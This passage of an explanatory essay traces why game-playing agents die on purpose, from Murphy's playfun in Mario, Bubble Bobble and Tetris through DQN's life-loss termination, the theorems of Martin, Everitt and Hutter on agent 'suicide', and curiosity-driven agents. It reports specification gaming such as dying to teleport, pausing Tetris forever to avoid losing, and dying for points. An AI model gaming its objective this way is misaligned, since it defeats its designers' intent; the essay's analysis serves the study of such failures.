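Each ordering is lexicographic, but playfun combines them by a weighted vote, so the overall objective is not lexicographic. In the simplest version Murphy describes, the score for moving from one memory state to another is the total weight of the orderings in which the new state is larger. Part of the search also subtracts the weight of the orderings in which it is smaller.

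A vote can override an ordering that puts lives first. Suppose that ordering has a weight of 0.5, and two others that put position first have weights of 0.4 each. If a death moves the character forward to a respawn point, the lives-first ordering goes down and the other two go up. The score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the death counts as progress. In the version that adds only the increases, the lost life subtracts nothing and the score is 0.8.

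The vote also doesn't depend on how much each ordering changes, so reaching a new world and moving one step to the right add the same amount to the score if they raise the same orderings.

Simple voting among orderings can count every step as progress even when the steps lead back to the starting state. This can happen with three orderings of equal weight, each with a different byte first, and three states of a game.

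| State | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Moving from A to B raises bytes 1 and 3 and lowers byte 2, so two orderings go up and one goes down. Moving from B to C raises bytes 1 and 2 and lowers byte 3. Moving from C to A raises bytes 2 and 3 and lowers byte 1. With a weight of 1 for each ordering, every move scores +1, even though the third returns the game to A.

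Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Every lexicographic ordering is transitive, so no single ordering could produce such a cycle. Murphy notes a related problem in the search, where the scores used to compare game states need not obey the triangle inequality, so comparing two states directly can give a different result from comparing them through a third.

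## 2013: searching with saved states, and why the characters died

Playfun, the second of Murphy's two programs, uses learnfun's weighted orderings to choose button presses. It plays inside an emulator that can make a save state, a complete copy of the console's state from which play can later resume. Playfun makes a save state, tries some presses and scores the resulting memory. It then restores the save state, tries other presses, and commits to the presses that scored best.

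The "time travel" in the title of Murphy's paper refers to restoring save states, not to anything that happens in the games. The finished recording contains only the button presses that playfun committed to. When a character dies in that recording, the game takes away a life and moves the character to the usual respawn point, as it normally would. Playfun can get a second try by restoring a save state, without losing a life, so the deaths need another explanation.

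### Looking ahead with 40 futures

Murphy began with a much simpler search. At every frame, the program tried all 256 combinations of the controller's eight buttons and kept the best. At best, Mario twitched on the spot, because one frame of input rarely changes anything by the next frame. Choosing among ten-frame chunks of the human recording, which Murphy calls motifs, worked better. But Mario still avoided enemies only by luck, and he was bad at getting over pipes because that requires holding the jump button for 40 to 50 frames.

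A character is often doomed some time before he dies. If Mario's jump is too short to clear a pit, he will fall in no matter what the player presses next. Murphy therefore made the program judge each move by playing several random continuations of 300 to 500 frames and counting the worst result against the move. Mario then jumped cleanly over enemies but hesitated in front of medium-sized pits. Murphy later decided that using the worst result was a mistake. The emulator always responds to the same presses in the same way, so a program that has found one good continuation can follow it exactly and ignore the bad ones.

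The version behind the published results keeps 40 continuations, or futures, from one round to the next. Each has a target length between 50 and 800 frames, or about 0.8 to 13 seconds. A round has four steps:

1. Cut the first ten frames off each future. These pieces are the candidates for the next move, and random motifs take the place of any duplicates.
2. Play each candidate from the current state and follow it with each of the 40 shortened futures in turn. Compare the memory at the end of each run with the memory at the start.
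3. Commit to the candidate with the best score.
4. Discard the five futures with the worst totals, replace seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best, and extend every future to its target length with more motifs.

Step 2 takes 1,600 runs. If the futures average 425 frames, halfway between the limits, the program emulates 680,000 frames to choose ten. At Murphy's figure of half a millisecond per frame, this takes 340 seconds of processor time. Murphy divided the work among as many as 12 processes and stored results for reuse, but 1,000 frames, less than 17 seconds of play, still took about an hour. More futures always seemed to improve the play, so Murphy chose 40 as a compromise between better play and the available computing power.

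Playfun scores both futures and candidates. A future's total is the sum of its results, both gains and losses, after all 40 candidates. A candidate's score is optimistic because it counts only the futures in which the orderings rise. Murphy does not give the exact formula for this score, but suppose it is the sum of the positive results, and the program has just two candidates and three futures.

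| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Candidate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Jump | 4 | −3 | −3 | 4 |
| Future's total | 5 | −2 | −2 | |

Playfun jumps, even though two of the three futures then end badly. Taking each candidate's highest result instead of the sum would lead to the same choice. Jumping makes sense if future 1 gets Mario across the pit, because the program can follow that future press by press. A future that ends in disaster never lowers a candidate's score, since at worst it adds nothing.

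According to Murphy, a future that makes a candidate look good is sure to be available in the next round. But step 4 discards futures with poor totals, and a future that works after only one of the 40 candidates could easily have one. Playfun might therefore find a precisely timed escape, commit to its first ten frames and then discard the rest.

The program also gives more weight to motifs that seem to bring progress, so it picks them more often. During development, this sometimes filled the pool with futures in which no buttons were pressed, because some counters in memory rise while the character waits. Murphy limited the weights and kept a few of the 40 futures completely random.

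### Going back over recent play

Every so often, playfun returns to a save state from several hundred frames earlier and searches for a better sequence of inputs than the one it played from there. It tries random presses, and it also edits the original sequence by swapping left with right and jump with run, blanking out some buttons, and deleting whole stretches. Murphy calls this backtracking. He added it to get Mario off the coin ledge in level 1-2, but it did not help there.

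To compare the old stretch with a replacement, playfun goes through each step by step. At every step, it adds the weight of the orderings that rose and subtracts the weight of those that fell. Let G(old) and G(new) be the two sums, and let E be the result of a vote between the two final states, positive if the new one is better. Playfun accepts a replacement only if G(new) is at least G(old), G(new) is above zero and E is above zero. The replacement's score is then

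G(new) − G(old) + E.

If the old stretch has a sum of 12 and the new one has a sum of 15, a vote of 0.5 gives a score of 3.5. If the vote is −0.5, playfun rejects the replacement despite its higher sum.

Backtracking could in principle remove a death from the recording, but the formula is biased toward keeping it, which Murphy does not discuss. Suppose a single ordering with a weight of 1 tracks Mario's position. A death moves him back a whole screen in one step, which subtracts 1 from the sum. If he then runs right for 99 steps, he gains 99, and the sum is 98 even though he has only covered the same ground again. Waiting safely at the edge of the pit for 100 steps gives a sum of 0, so it cannot replace the death. Clearing the pit and running on for 100 steps would give 100 and could replace it, but only if playfun found the right jump.

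Backtracking also runs on a fixed schedule, whether or not the character is in trouble. For future work, Murphy suggests backtracking repeatedly, and further each time, whenever Mario has so few options that he "contemplates suicide".

### What happened in the games

Murphy tuned playfun on Super Mario Bros. and then ran it on six other games with the same settings. In the run that finally got through level 1-2, Mario went straight into the first pit of 1-3, which Murphy calls trivial. Murphy thought this was probably the best future available, because dying set Mario back only one screen, the objective did not include lives, and the other futures were probably making little progress. The level requires a lot of jumping, and Murphy suspected that playfun needed more than 40 futures to handle it. Mario later had some success in 1-3 but "eventually suicides too many times".

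The size of the setback matters less directly than Murphy's explanation suggests, because the vote doesn't depend on how far an ordering moves. A short setback helps because Mario can make up the lost ground before the future ends. If he respawns after 300 frames, he has about eight seconds left in an 800-frame future to return to the pit and get past it.

Master Higgins, the hero of Hudson's Adventure Island, also runs to the right and sometimes jumps into holes, "probably for the same reason", in Murphy's words. He bumps into rocks until his health is almost gone and only then becomes careful. After several levels, he loses his last life by jumping into a vibrating skull surrounded by fireballs.

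Each cave in Bubble Bobble fills a single screen. The player controls Bub, a small dinosaur who traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. Murphy writes that Bub wastes his lives at first, which is common in games with a short wait before respawning, where dying "just looks like a fast way of warping to the corner". Bub also spends time at the beginning hiding in the bottom-left corner.

On his last life, Bub stops wasting chances. When the situation looks bad, playfun pauses the game. One pause lasts about a thousand frames, and after it Bub kills three monsters in quick succession. Pausing gives the search more time, because playfun can replace 12 of its 40 futures every ten frames while the monsters stand still. A thousand frames allows about 1,200 replacements. Murphy thinks playfun also scores pausing as modest progress, because values such as the position in the music keep rising. Bub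 reached level 5, while Murphy's own recording stopped at the start of level 4.

Pac-Man died for a different reason. He was very good at avoiding ghosts and even ran straight at them, because playfun had already tried the move and found that they would turn away in time. But he ended up so far from the last dots that none of the futures brought him near them. The futures were long enough to include a death, but no direction offered any gain, so he ran into the ghosts and died on the first level with 13 dots left. A discount factor would have given a distant dot a small value, whereas playfun gives no value to anything beyond the end of its futures.

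In Tetris, playfun avoided losing by pausing just before the piece that would have ended the game and never resuming. It had stacked the pieces badly and had not completed a single line, possibly because placing a piece earns a few points. A commenter in the online discussion *NES-game playing AI*, which began within weeks of the paper, pointed out that Bub was not trapped in Bubble Bobble, so the extra search eventually found a way out, but no sequence of presses could rescue the Tetris stack. Another commenter argued that playfun would have paused before losing even if it had looked far enough ahead to complete lines.

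### Four explanations for the deaths

Murphy's comments contain four possible explanations for the deaths. The character may gain from being moved to the respawn point, or losing a life may carry no penalty. The futures the search considers may end before the consequences of a death appear in memory. Or the search may have too few good futures to choose from.

If the characters died because respawning moved them somewhere better, they should die mostly where the orderings rank the respawn point above their current position. Mario's death in the pit does not fit this explanation, because the respawn point is behind him. Bub's deaths might fit, but only if the orderings favour the corner, and Murphy observes that Bubble Bobble has no obvious spatial direction of progress. The paper includes no graph of the orderings for this game.

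A death could also raise some orderings regardless of the new location. One of the Super Mario Bros. orderings rose most smoothly between levels, probably because of timers. If the screen that follows a death uses the same timers, dying could raise that ordering in the same way. Murphy does not mention this possibility, but it would be easy to check by plotting the orderings during a death.

Most orderings leave out lives, which removes a reason for the agent to stay alive but does not give it a reason to die. On its own, this would lead to careless deaths in no particular place, whenever the futures in which the agent survives score no better than those in which it dies. Murphy's account of Mario includes two further conditions, that the setback from dying is short and that no better futures are available.

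Murphy notes that the game's memory changes little at the moment of death. The loss appears only when the game shows the screen between lives and resets the character, so playfun "cannot properly avoid death" unless its longest future is longer than the wait before respawning. If the wait were 300 frames and the target lengths were spread evenly from 50 to 800, a third of the futures would end before the respawn, and some of their counters would still be rising.

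This explanation predicts the most wasted lives in games with a long wait, where more futures end too early. Murphy reports that wasted lives are common in games with a short wait, so the explanation fits Bub's deaths poorly. The same effect might still contribute to Mario's deaths.

**Too few good futures.** Random play rarely survives for long in a dangerous level. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each second, a new 13-second future has a 5.5% chance of avoiding death, so about two out of 40 will survive. At 70% per second, the expected number falls to 0.4, and usually none survives. Playfun would then often have to choose among futures that all end in death. The real search does better because it keeps its best futures, but the example shows why looking further ahead also requires more futures.

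This explanation predicts deaths at difficult obstacles, which fits a level like 1-3. It also fits the skull that killed Master Higgins, since a character on his last life cannot gain from a respawn. It fits Bub less well, because the start button was among his motifs from the beginning, so playfun could have paused during his earlier lives to look for better futures, as it did on the last one. Murphy does not say whether it did. If it did not, dying probably scored at least as well as pausing while Bub had lives to spare.

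Bub's caution on his last life does not show whether he died earlier because respawning moved him somewhere useful or because dying carried no penalty. Both explanations predict this caution, because the game does not put him back in the cave after his last death.

### Runs that could tell them apart

Someone with the program could test the explanations by changing one thing at a time. According to the instructions Murphy published as Tom 7, many of the constants are in the source code, so changing them means recompiling the program. The table shows how many deaths each explanation predicts compared with the original program.

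| Change | Gain from relocation | Death costs nothing | Futures too short | Too few good futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respawn the character where he died | Far fewer | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Subtract a large penalty when the number of lives falls | Far fewer | Far fewer | About the same, if futures end before the number falls | About the same |
| Make every future longer than the wait before respawning | About the same | About the same | Far fewer | The same or more |
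| Keep 400 futures instead of 40 | About the same | Somewhat fewer | About the same | Far fewer |

In the 2013 discussion on TASVideos, Patashu guessed that playfun could finish simple platform games if it were more "death-averse" and looked a little further ahead. Those are the second and third changes in the table. Making both changes together might well reduce the deaths, but it would not show which one was responsible.

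Examining one death closely could reveal more than counting many. Playfun regularly saves its chosen button presses as a recording, so an experimenter could replay one until just before Mario jumps into the pit and make a save state there. A much larger search from that point could find the best future in which he dies and the best in which he survives. If the fatal one scores higher under the original orderings, even well after the respawn, the objective itself favours the death. Tom 7 also supplied a program, scopefun, that draws the orderings for each frame of a recording, which would show what rises when the character comes back.

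If survival scores higher, the search is at fault. Finding out how would require knowing which futures playfun was considering when it made the fatal move. If none of the 40 survived, playfun had too few good futures to choose from. If one survived but scored lower than futures that ended before the respawn, those futures were too short. The recording contains only the button presses playfun chose, so this test requires a new run that logs all 40 futures and their scores. Murphy's paper reports no such log and no comparison between different numbers or lengths of futures.

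### "Dying to Teleport"

Early readers were more interested in Mario's death than in Bub's. A commenter in *NES-game playing AI* cited Mario's jump into the pit as a move that scored well under the learned objective but that people would not consider a good idea, though the commenter placed it in "level 2" instead of level 1-3.

Bub's deaths became better known through the list of specification gaming examples that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published in 2018. An early copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has an entry called "Dying to Teleport" and credits Alex Meiburg with submitting it. According to the entry, playfun dies on purpose in Bubble Bobble to "teleport to the respawn location". The entry does not mention speed or identify a faulty goal.

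A later copy, titled *Goal Misgeneralisation* and including examples from 2023, adds both. It lists the intended goal as playing Bubble Bobble "in a human-like manner" and the misspecified goal as "Maximize score". According to this copy, playfun died because dying was faster than moving to the respawn point normally.

All of this comes from a single remark Murphy made in parentheses. Murphy wrote that dying looked like a fast way to reach the corner but did not time it against walking there. The remark also covers a group of games with short respawn times, so it reads more like a passing explanation than a finding about Bub.

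Speed would also matter less to playfun than the later entry implies. Suppose Bub can reach the corner in 90 frames by walking or in 60 by dying. The program compares only the start and end of each future, so in any future longer than 90 frames, both routes can end with Bub in the corner. Dying has a direct advantage only in futures that last 60 to 90 frames, which are 4% of the total if the lengths are spread evenly. In longer futures, the 30 frames saved help only if Bub can do something else with them.

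A more likely advantage is that dying is easy to find by chance. Random presses will rarely take Bub straight to the corner, but he respawns there whenever a monster touches him and he has a life left. Death would therefore be a reliable way for a random search to reach the corner, even if walking were faster. This is an inference from how playfun works, and confirming it, like confirming the claim about speed, would require a log of the futures.

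"Maximize score" is a simplification too. The orderings playfun uses to choose moves can include the score along with positions, timers and counters. Murphy thought the score might be in all of the Super Mario Bros. orderings but did not check, to avoid adjusting the program to one game. The paper does not list the orderings for Bubble Bobble. "Maximize score" would suit Pac-Man better, since Murphy describes the score as that game's fairly straightforward objective.

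Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, a 2018 article about Krakovna's list, makes the same simplification in reporting that Murphy "used high scores" to teach programs to play. It also states that the points for placing Tetris pieces caused the bad stacking, though Murphy wrote only that they "may be" the cause. The later copy of the list also gives "Maximize score" as the faulty goal in Tetris. A paused game earns no points, so the score alone does not explain why pausing would look like progress. Counters that keep rising might explain it.

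The difference affects how a designer would try to stop the deaths. If playfun had really maximized the score, Bub would have died only when dying led to more points, and a large enough deduction for each lost life would have prevented the deaths. Under Murphy's objective, that deduction would change only the orderings that include the score, and the others could still outweigh them.

The intended goal in the later entry also only partly matches Murphy's. Murphy compares playfun with human players and admits that it imitates them poorly in some games. But he also lists bug exploitation among the program's impressive abilities and calls such play a delight. In one run, Mario bumps into an enemy above him just as he starts to fall. The game counts this as a stomp because he is moving downward, and the extra bounce carries him to a platform he could not otherwise have reached.

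Krakovna's list is meant for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The entry on Bub's early deaths belongs there if the orderings really favoured the corner, or some other change that came with respawning, but not if playfun died only because it missed a higher-scoring future in which Bub survived.

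## 2015 to 2018: telling Atari agents what death means

Murphy's program inferred what counted as progress from a recording and had no way to learn that losing a life was bad. Two years later, a DeepMind team led by Volodymyr Mnih gave that information directly to their Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent that learned dozens of Atari 2600 games from the picture and the score, with the same settings for every game. During training, the team treated each lost life as the end of the game, although the game continued. This method, called life-loss termination, removes the usual reason for a death warp, but it also trains the agent on false information about what happens after a death. Over the next three years, researchers came to disagree about whether to use it.

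### One flag in the training data

DQN uses a neural network to estimate a Q-value for each action the agent could take, based on the last four frames. An action's Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves that help it explore.

After every move, the training program stores a record with five entries: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and a flag that marks whether the next state is terminal. It later draws records at random and adjusts the network so that each Q-value moves closer to a target. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, reproduce the rule for the target. With r for the reward and γ for the discount factor, the target is

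- r + γ × (the highest Q-value in the next state), if play continues;
- r alone, if the next state is terminal.

Life-loss termination changes only the flag recorded with the fatal move, which now marks the next state as terminal. The character still respawns, and the agent still plays its remaining lives.

In the maze from the first section, dying takes 10 steps, and the agent then walks 5 more to the reward of 100. Suppose the character dies on the first of those 10 steps and the agent waits through the other nine. After the fatal step, the reward is 14 steps away, so that state is worth 86.9. The fatal step earns no reward, so its target is 0 + 0.99 × 86.9, or 86.0. Walking to the reward without dying is worth 66.9, so the agent chooses to die. With the flag set, the target for the fatal step is 0, so the agent walks instead.

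### The price this puts on a life

Setting the flag has the same effect as subtracting all the reward the agent would have collected after the death. In the maze, that penalty is 86.0. Unlike a fixed penalty, it scales with the rewards available, so it would rise to 860 if the corner held 1,000 instead of 100.

This is especially useful for DQN, which replaces every reward with 1, 0 or −1 according to its sign so that games with different scoring systems can share the same settings. With a single reward of 1 in the corner, dying is worth 0.86 and walking 0.67, so a penalty of 1 for each lost life would be enough to make walking the better choice. But if the corner holds ten rewards, collected one per step, dying is worth about 1.8 more than walking. A penalty converted in the same way can't exceed 1, so it would be too small.

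With the flag, the agent counts only what it can earn before its next death, so the number of lives it has left no longer matters. An extra life that brings no points is worth nothing to it, and it should play about as carefully on its first life as on its last, unlike Bub in Bubble Bobble.

Under life-loss termination, the agent still maximizes a single sum of rewards rather than ranking survival first, so enough points can make up for a lost life. Roderick and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that it tells the agent to avoid losing a life "at all costs". If the agent must choose between a certain 50 points and a gamble with a 60% chance of 100 points and a 40% chance of death, it takes the gamble, which is worth 60 points on average. A reward that arrives on the fatal step also counts. If touching a monster in the maze earned 70 points and killed the character,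 dying would be worth 70, which is more than the 66.9 for walking.

### Why the agent needed telling

An agent trained on whole games could in principle learn for itself that losing a life is bad, because when it loses lives quickly, the game ends sooner and it scores less. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) say in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that this is often difficult. The Arcade Learning Environment is the software most researchers use to run Atari games for their agents.

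Discounting probably accounts for much of the difficulty. DQN chooses an action every four frames, or 15 times a second, so a minute of play is 900 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward a minute away counts for about 0.0001 of its full value. If losing a life now means the game ends in two minutes instead of three, the difference in discounted reward is far too small to affect what the agent does. Losing a life affects the agent's choices mainly through the short delay before it respawns and the place where it reappears.

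According to Machado and colleagues, researchers usually compare agents by the undiscounted sum of rewards over a whole game, although agents generally score higher on that measure when they train on discounted rewards. Dying in the maze adds nothing to that sum and uses up a life, so the agent prefers it only because of discounting. Life-loss termination corrects that preference by adding a second distortion in the opposite direction.

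### Breakout and Seaquest

Roderick and colleagues, at Brown University, rebuilt DQN to find out which details other researchers would need to match the published scores. The original paper mentioned life-loss termination only briefly, but the team found it essential. The Arcade Learning Environment tracked the number of lives in each game but did not expose it through every interface, so they had to modify the software to get it.

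They trained agents on two games, with and without the device. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and loses a life by letting the ball drop. In Seaquest, the player can lose a life by running into a shark. They tested each agent every 250,000 training steps.

| Game | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Scores rise much faster with life-loss termination | From about halfway, average scores are similar, but they vary much more without it |
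| Seaquest | Scores are higher with life-loss termination | Scores are still higher with it |

The device mainly saved training time in Breakout, but in Seaquest, which has more moving objects and longer games, the agent without it never caught up.

Two games are a small sample, and Breakout is especially favourable to marking deaths, because the longer the player keeps the ball in play, the more bricks it breaks. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that an agent can reach a high score in Breakout if it receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive. Marking deaths in such a game therefore gives the agent most of the information it needs to score well.

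DQN's scores also swing widely during training. Roderick and colleagues mention that an agent averaging over 400 in Breakout may average only about 200 after another large batch of training. Such swings could partly explain a gap between two learning curves, although this is less likely for Seaquest, where the gap lasted throughout training.

### "Difficult to imagine"

Roderick and colleagues considered the extra information reasonable because many people know that losing a life is bad the first time they play an Atari game. They added that it is "difficult to imagine situations" in which an agent would do best by losing one. Speedrunners had been finding such situations for years, though mostly in games for later machines and to save time. On the Atari, agents learned between 2016 and 2018 to die on purpose in Road Runner to score more points.

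Roderick and colleagues raised two theoretical objections. The first is that if every life is a separate episode, the starting state of each life depends on how well the agent played the one before. In Breakout, for example, an agent that breaks many bricks in one life begins the next with few left. This makes the process non-Markovian, meaning that the probabilities of what comes next depend on the agent's earlier play as well as on the current state and action.

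An agent that treats each life as final has no reason to leave the game in a good state for the next one, a practical consequence they do not discuss. It would use up a limited supply of ammunition just before dying, even if the game did not replace it.

Their second objection is that many tasks provide no such signal. A robot has no counter of remaining lives, and neither do many open-ended games. An agent that depends on the signal may therefore do worse on other tasks than its Atari scores suggest.

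### A game where the signal hurt

In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) trained agents both with and without information about deaths while testing a new learning rule. The two sets of runs also differed in length and in whether the controls sometimes failed to respond, so comparing them cannot show what effect the information about deaths had. The paper makes no experimental objection to life-loss termination, although it is sometimes cited as the source of the main one.

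The objection comes from an appendix to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016). The paper focuses on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most agents of the time scored almost nothing. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, avoid a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. An agent that moves at random almost never gets that far, so it receives no reward to learn from.

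Bellemare and colleagues gave their agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, equal to 0.01 divided by the square root of (N + 0.01), where N is an estimate of how many times the agent has seen similar screens. The agent earns 0.1 for a completely new screen and 0.001 for one it has seen a hundred times. They trained the agent for 200 million frames with and without life-loss termination, using two versions of the game. In the stochastic version, the game repeats the agent's previous action in place of a quarter of its inputs.

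| Version of the game | Average score with life-loss termination | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 142.50 | 1,127.05 |
| Deterministic | 273.70 | 273.70 |

In the stochastic version, the agent's best score was 3,600 when training did not treat a lost life as the end of the episode, compared with 500 when it did. Bellemare and colleagues were not surprised, because losing a life in this game, "and in fact in most games", is very different from starting a new game.

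The size of the effect is uncertain, though the paper is clear about its direction. Bellemare and colleagues introduce the finding as anecdotal. The two deterministic averages are identical to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. The paper's full table of scores also gives 142.50 for the stochastic version, but the accompanying text says that those runs did not use life-loss termination, so at least one of the labels must be wrong.

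An invented example shows how the device could hold an agent back in a game like this. Suppose the character faces a dangerous jump with 100 points on the far side. It succeeds one time in ten and respawns in front of the jump after each failure. It can instead take a safe exit worth 15 points, but then it can't return to the jump. The character has five lives, and rewards are not discounted.

If every life is final, the jump is worth 10 points on average and the agent takes the exit. In the actual game, an agent that jumps until it runs out of lives has a 41% chance of getting across, so it averages 41 points. It averages 44 if it jumps on its first four lives and takes the exit on the last. An agent trained with life-loss termination cannot find either plan, because its targets leave out everything that happens after a failed jump.

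### Ending episodes only at game over

In 2017, when both ways of ending episodes were common, Machado and colleagues recommended using only game over. They cited the Montezuma's Revenge result and also argued that agents should receive as little information as possible about particular games, because the Arcade Learning Environment is meant to test general ability. Somebody has to locate the number of lives in each game's memory before a training program can use it. DQN therefore received some of the help that Murphy had tried to do without, although it was the same kind for every game.

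The two ways of ending episodes also made published scores hard to compare. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) describe Dopamine, a set of programs they built at Google for training Atari agents. They list the settings behind the published results for DQN and three of its successors, C51, Rainbow and IQN. All four used life-loss termination. Dopamine followed Machado and colleagues' advice and turned it off by default, but researchers could turn it back on with a single option.

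Castro and colleagues trained agents with episodes that ended at each lost life and with episodes that ended only at game over, using five runs for each setting. Ending episodes at a lost life improved scores in some of the simpler games. The choice could make a dramatic difference, although less so for DQN than for the newer agents. Two papers could therefore report different improvements over DQN for the same algorithm only because they ended their episodes differently.

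By contrast, Castro and colleagues cite the Montezuma's Revenge result and explain that the agent cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. This accurately describes the training targets, whatever the exact scores were. Exaggerating the consequences does little harm in Breakout, where the true ones are bad enough already, but it can keep an agent from trying in a game that requires many failed attempts.

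### Two theorems about final death

In DQN's rule, a terminal state is worth 0 because the program counts no reward after it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, examines the consequences of giving death a value of 0. Its idealised agents always take the action with the highest value, and no real computer could run the most general of them.

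At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Normally, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter let the sum be less than 1 and treat the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. If an action leads to one response with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the chance of death. After death there are no more observations, actions or rewards.

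They first show that this is equivalent to moving the agent into a state that it can never leave and where every reward is 0. With this death state, the sum that defines the agent's value has extra terms for the time spent there, but each is multiplied by a reward of 0, so the total is the same. An action that is certain to kill the agent immediately is therefore worth 0.

The two theorems assume that the agent knows how its environment works and always has at least one action whose value is not 0.

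If no reward is ever negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. Such an action is worth 0. By assumption, some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative, so the fatal action is not the best one.

**If every reward is negative, the agent chooses certain, immediate death whenever it can.** That choice is again worth 0, while any action the agent might survive is worth less than 0, because it risks a negative reward with no positive reward to offset it.

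Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step, and no other rewards, in a game that ends only when it dies. With a discount factor of 0.99, playing on forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100. Death is worth 0, so the agent dies at the first opportunity. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the agent receives 1 per step, playing on is worth 100, and the agent avoids death.

Moving rewards from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-0 scale turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best, because death is still worth zero. In a game that never ends, the same shift would normally leave the agent's choices unchanged, because it would change the value of every option by the same amount.

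Many games mix positive and negative rewards, and neither theorem covers them. In the maze, suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 per step, has one life left and can die immediately without a penalty. After discounting, the reward is worth 66.9 and the penalties for the 40-step walk total 33.1, so walking is worth 33.8 and the agent walks. At 68 steps, walking is still barely worthwhile, but at 69 its value falls below 0 and the agent dies instead. A designer who adds a small penalty to make an agent hurry may therefore find that it behaves well in small mazes but dies on purpose in larger ones.

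### What a dead agent cannot learn

An agent that has to learn about its environment also has the problem that it can never observe its own final death. Suppose it starts by giving a 50% probability to each step carrying a 10% risk of death, and 50% to there being no risk. If it survives 10 steps, the probability it gives to the 10% risk falls to 26%. After 50 steps it is about 0.5%, even if the risk is real and the agent has just been lucky. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves a general version of this result for an agent that keeps surviving.

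An Atari agent can learn from its own deaths because the game lets it die thousands of times and its training program records each one. Life-loss termination treats each death as final when setting the agent's learning targets, even though the agent goes on to play and die again. This is possible only in a simulation or a game with respawning.

### When play continues, the sign is not enough

The theorems apply to an Atari agent only if death is final under its objective, either because the agent is on its last life or because its designer uses life-loss termination. If the character respawns and later rewards still count, death is worth whatever the agent can earn from the respawn point.

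The table compares the two kinds of death in four cases. The discount factor is 0.99, respawning takes 10 steps, and the agent has lives to spare. Penalties continue during the delay, but rewards do not.

| Case | Playing on | Dying, if death is final | Dying, if the character respawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 per step, with no way out | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Penalty of 1 per step until the exit, which is 5 steps from here and 30 from the respawn point | −4.9 | 0 | −33.1 |
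| Reward of 1 per step everywhere | 100 | 0 | 90.4 |
| Reward of 100 in the corner of the maze | 66.9 | 0 | 86.0 |

If death is final, the agent dies in the two cases with penalties and keeps playing in the two with rewards, as the theorems require. This pattern no longer holds if the character respawns. In the first case, the agent has no preference between dying and playing on, because it receives the same penalties wherever it is. In the second, it never receives a positive reward but still avoids death, because dying would take it farther from the exit. In the maze, it dies even though it never receives a negative reward.

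Details of the respawn delay can also determine whether the agent dies on purpose. If penalties stopped while the character was respawning, dying in the first case would be worth −90.4 instead of −100. The agent would then die repeatedly to get ten steps without a penalty each time.

The second case also shows a danger of combining life-loss termination with a per-step penalty. The agent is only five steps from the exit, but the training targets make death worth 0 and reaching the exit worth −4.9, so it learns to die. A reward of more than about 5.2 for reaching the exit would prevent this. For an exit 30 steps away, the reward would have to exceed 35.

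Few Atari games create this problem, since almost all of them give mostly positive rewards, but Pitfall! might. Machado and colleagues note that random play in this game is more likely to lose points than to gain them, and that many simple agents learn to stay where they are. Standing still and dying both avoid further losses, so an agent trained with life-loss termination has little reason to prefer one to the other, though neither would help it find the treasure that earns points.

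### Curious agents and the familiar start

Burda and colleagues went further than Machado and colleagues had recommended and removed even the game-over signal. They wanted to know how well agents could play from curiosity alone, without receiving points during training. The signal would have spoiled the experiment by revealing which outcomes to avoid.

Burda and colleagues' agents had a second neural network that predicted what the game would show next, and the reward was the size of its error. As the network learned to predict a part of the game, the agent earned less for visiting it. The return included rewards from after game over, in the next game. They describe death in this setting as "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring".

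The agents nevertheless avoided dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death sent an agent back to the beginning of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball breaks more of them, and losing the last life restores the full wall. Staying alive therefore kept the agent in less predictable situations, where it happened to score points.

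The same break-even condition explains this result, with the start of the game as the respawn point. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step in an unfamiliar part of a game and would keep earning that if it survived. Playing on is worth 50. Dying is worth about 25, because the agent then spends 100 steps in familiar areas at 0.1 per step before returning to the same place. The agent therefore avoids death without any penalty or signal that a game has ended.

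The experiment covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros. The curious agents outscored a randomly moving agent in 75% of the Atari games with one way of encoding the picture for the predictions, and in 70% with another. They also got through several levels of Super Mario Bros. But in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play, so avoiding familiar situations does not always lead to a good score.

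This reason to avoid death also depends on where the game sends the character after death. Under Burda and colleagues' explanation, their agents would have much less reason to stay alive if each new game began somewhere unfamiliar. An agent stuck in a room it could already predict perfectly would earn no reward by staying, and dying could be its quickest way to see something new.

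## 2016 to 2018: agents that learned to die for points

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers described Atari agents that died on purpose because dying raised their scores. This is a kind of score exploit, a term Bellemare and colleagues defined in the 2016 paper that also reported the Montezuma's Revenge result.

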